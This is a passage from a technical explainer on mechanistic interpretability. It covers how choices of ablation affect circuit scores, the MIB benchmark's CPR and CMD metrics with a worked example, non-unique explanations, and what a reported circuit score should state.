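Knowing a model's mechanism does not necessarily show which method is right. Miller and colleagues tested tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had generated directly from a program. One program reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the resulting network gives an attention head only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every text, so resampling leaves this information unchanged and the connection appears irrelevant. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the connection appears essential.

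Both are correct, because they are answers to different questions. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had appeared to fail on this model, but they all used resampling, and the researchers had graded them against the answer from zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the methods and the grading, and had all three methods search for connections, each found the circuit perfectly. The team concludes that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

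This applies to the induction scores. The previous-token head depends on position codes, but both of Redwood's studies leave these codes intact because every text has the same ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that one can treat the codes as unimportant for this reason. An explanation could therefore score 100% on these tests without describing how the previous-token head finds the previous token.

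The choice of replacement can change which heads seem to matter. In GPT-2 small, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that adding noise to the number reaching head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, while patching in a different number left the probability at 88.0%. They speculate that this head helps the model recognise a number before the hyphen. If so, the head would matter for predicting that a number comes next, but not for choosing which one.

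### A common benchmark

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes many of these choices in advance. It supplies a set of models and tasks, and each task's definition includes the counterfactual inputs and the measure of performance. It is designed to compare methods of finding circuits, so it doesn't grade individual explanations.

The benchmark starts from a ratio f, which is 0 when a circuit recovers none of the model's performance and 1 when it performs the same as the model. A method that finds circuits has to rank the model's parts by importance, and the researcher then decides how many to keep. To prevent this cutoff from affecting the comparison, the benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, draws the curve and derives two numbers from it:

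- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have an f of 0.5 when they contain less than a quarter of the model, 1.25 when they contain between a quarter and three-quarters, and 1 above that. The CPR is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.0, the same as for a method whose circuits always match the model exactly. The CMD is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25, whereas the exact match would get 0. The scores differ because excess performance at one size can offset a shortfall at another in the CPR, while the CMD counts both as errors.

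Comparing sizes requires a common unit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, explains that keeping a component counts as keeping all of its outgoing connections, and keeping one of its d dimensions counts as 1/d of that.

Having two measures settles an ambiguity in the older scores. The CPR suits researchers who want to find the parts that help the model do a task, while the CMD suits those who want to find everything that affects its performance, including parts that make it worse. The off-by-one circuit raised this problem, because leaving out head 36.6 improved the circuit's score even though the head behaves much like the others. If the aim is to reproduce the model, leaving the head out is a mistake.

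However, the second measure doesn't fully achieve its purpose. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), which reports the measure in an appendix, objects that a method can score worse for correctly identifying parts that work against the task. Because these parts have strong effects, the method adds them to the circuit early. The circuit then performs much worse than the full model, which raises the CMD. A method that overlooked the same parts could score better.

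Redwood's series of explanations resembles such a curve in that its scores rise as the explanations keep more of the original input. But each explanation is a hand-made hypothesis, and nobody has defined a size for "three token positions and a special rule for punctuation". A benchmark of this kind can standardise scores for lists of components far more easily than scores for claims about what those components do.

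### Several explanations with the same score

Even with every choice fixed, a high score doesn't rule out other explanations that would score just as well. In the majority vote among five identical components, each of the ten possible sets of three gets a perfect score.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for such alternatives. They trained networks on simple Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are either true or false. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation, which is impossible in a language model.

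They tried both usual approaches: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for it inside the network. Neither led to a unique answer. With the first, several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the network's internal space.

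The result may exaggerate the problem for language models. A Boolean function of three inputs has only eight possible cases, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Web text offers many more, and an explanation that keeps passing tests on new text becomes harder to replace with a rival. But a large network also has far more parts from which rival explanations can be built, and in GPT-2 one group of heads can readily do the work of another. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

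A circuit can also score highly on a task without being very specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. The component-level circuits were good by the usual standards, since they contained mostly the same parts from one example of a task to the next, and ablating these parts did more damage than ablating a random set of equal size. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped heavily, because they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. The neuron-level circuits differed between tasks, but they also varied from one example of a task to the next.

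The best protection against both problems is to test an explanation in several ways that are unlikely to fail together. The explanation of induction heads is better supported in this respect than most explanations of circuits, because the evidence for matching and copying comes from both the heads' weights and their behaviour on random tokens.

### What a score has to state

A reader can interpret a percentage only if the researchers also report:

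- the behaviour, the data and the measure, including whether errors on different examples can cancel
- what they replaced, what they put in its place, and whether this was the explanation's own parts or everything else
- the raw values at 0% and 100%, and how a simple guess would score
- how much of the model the explanation leaves in place, and how well random or deliberately wrong alternatives of the same size perform
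- how much the score varies between examples

Redwood's 89% meets some of these requirements. The write-up, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, describes the data and the replacements and gives the losses at 0% and 100%, so a reader can work out that the loss under this explanation is about 0.166 nats. It doesn't report how much the result varies between texts, or the score for a deliberately wrong explanation that leaves the same amount of the model in place.
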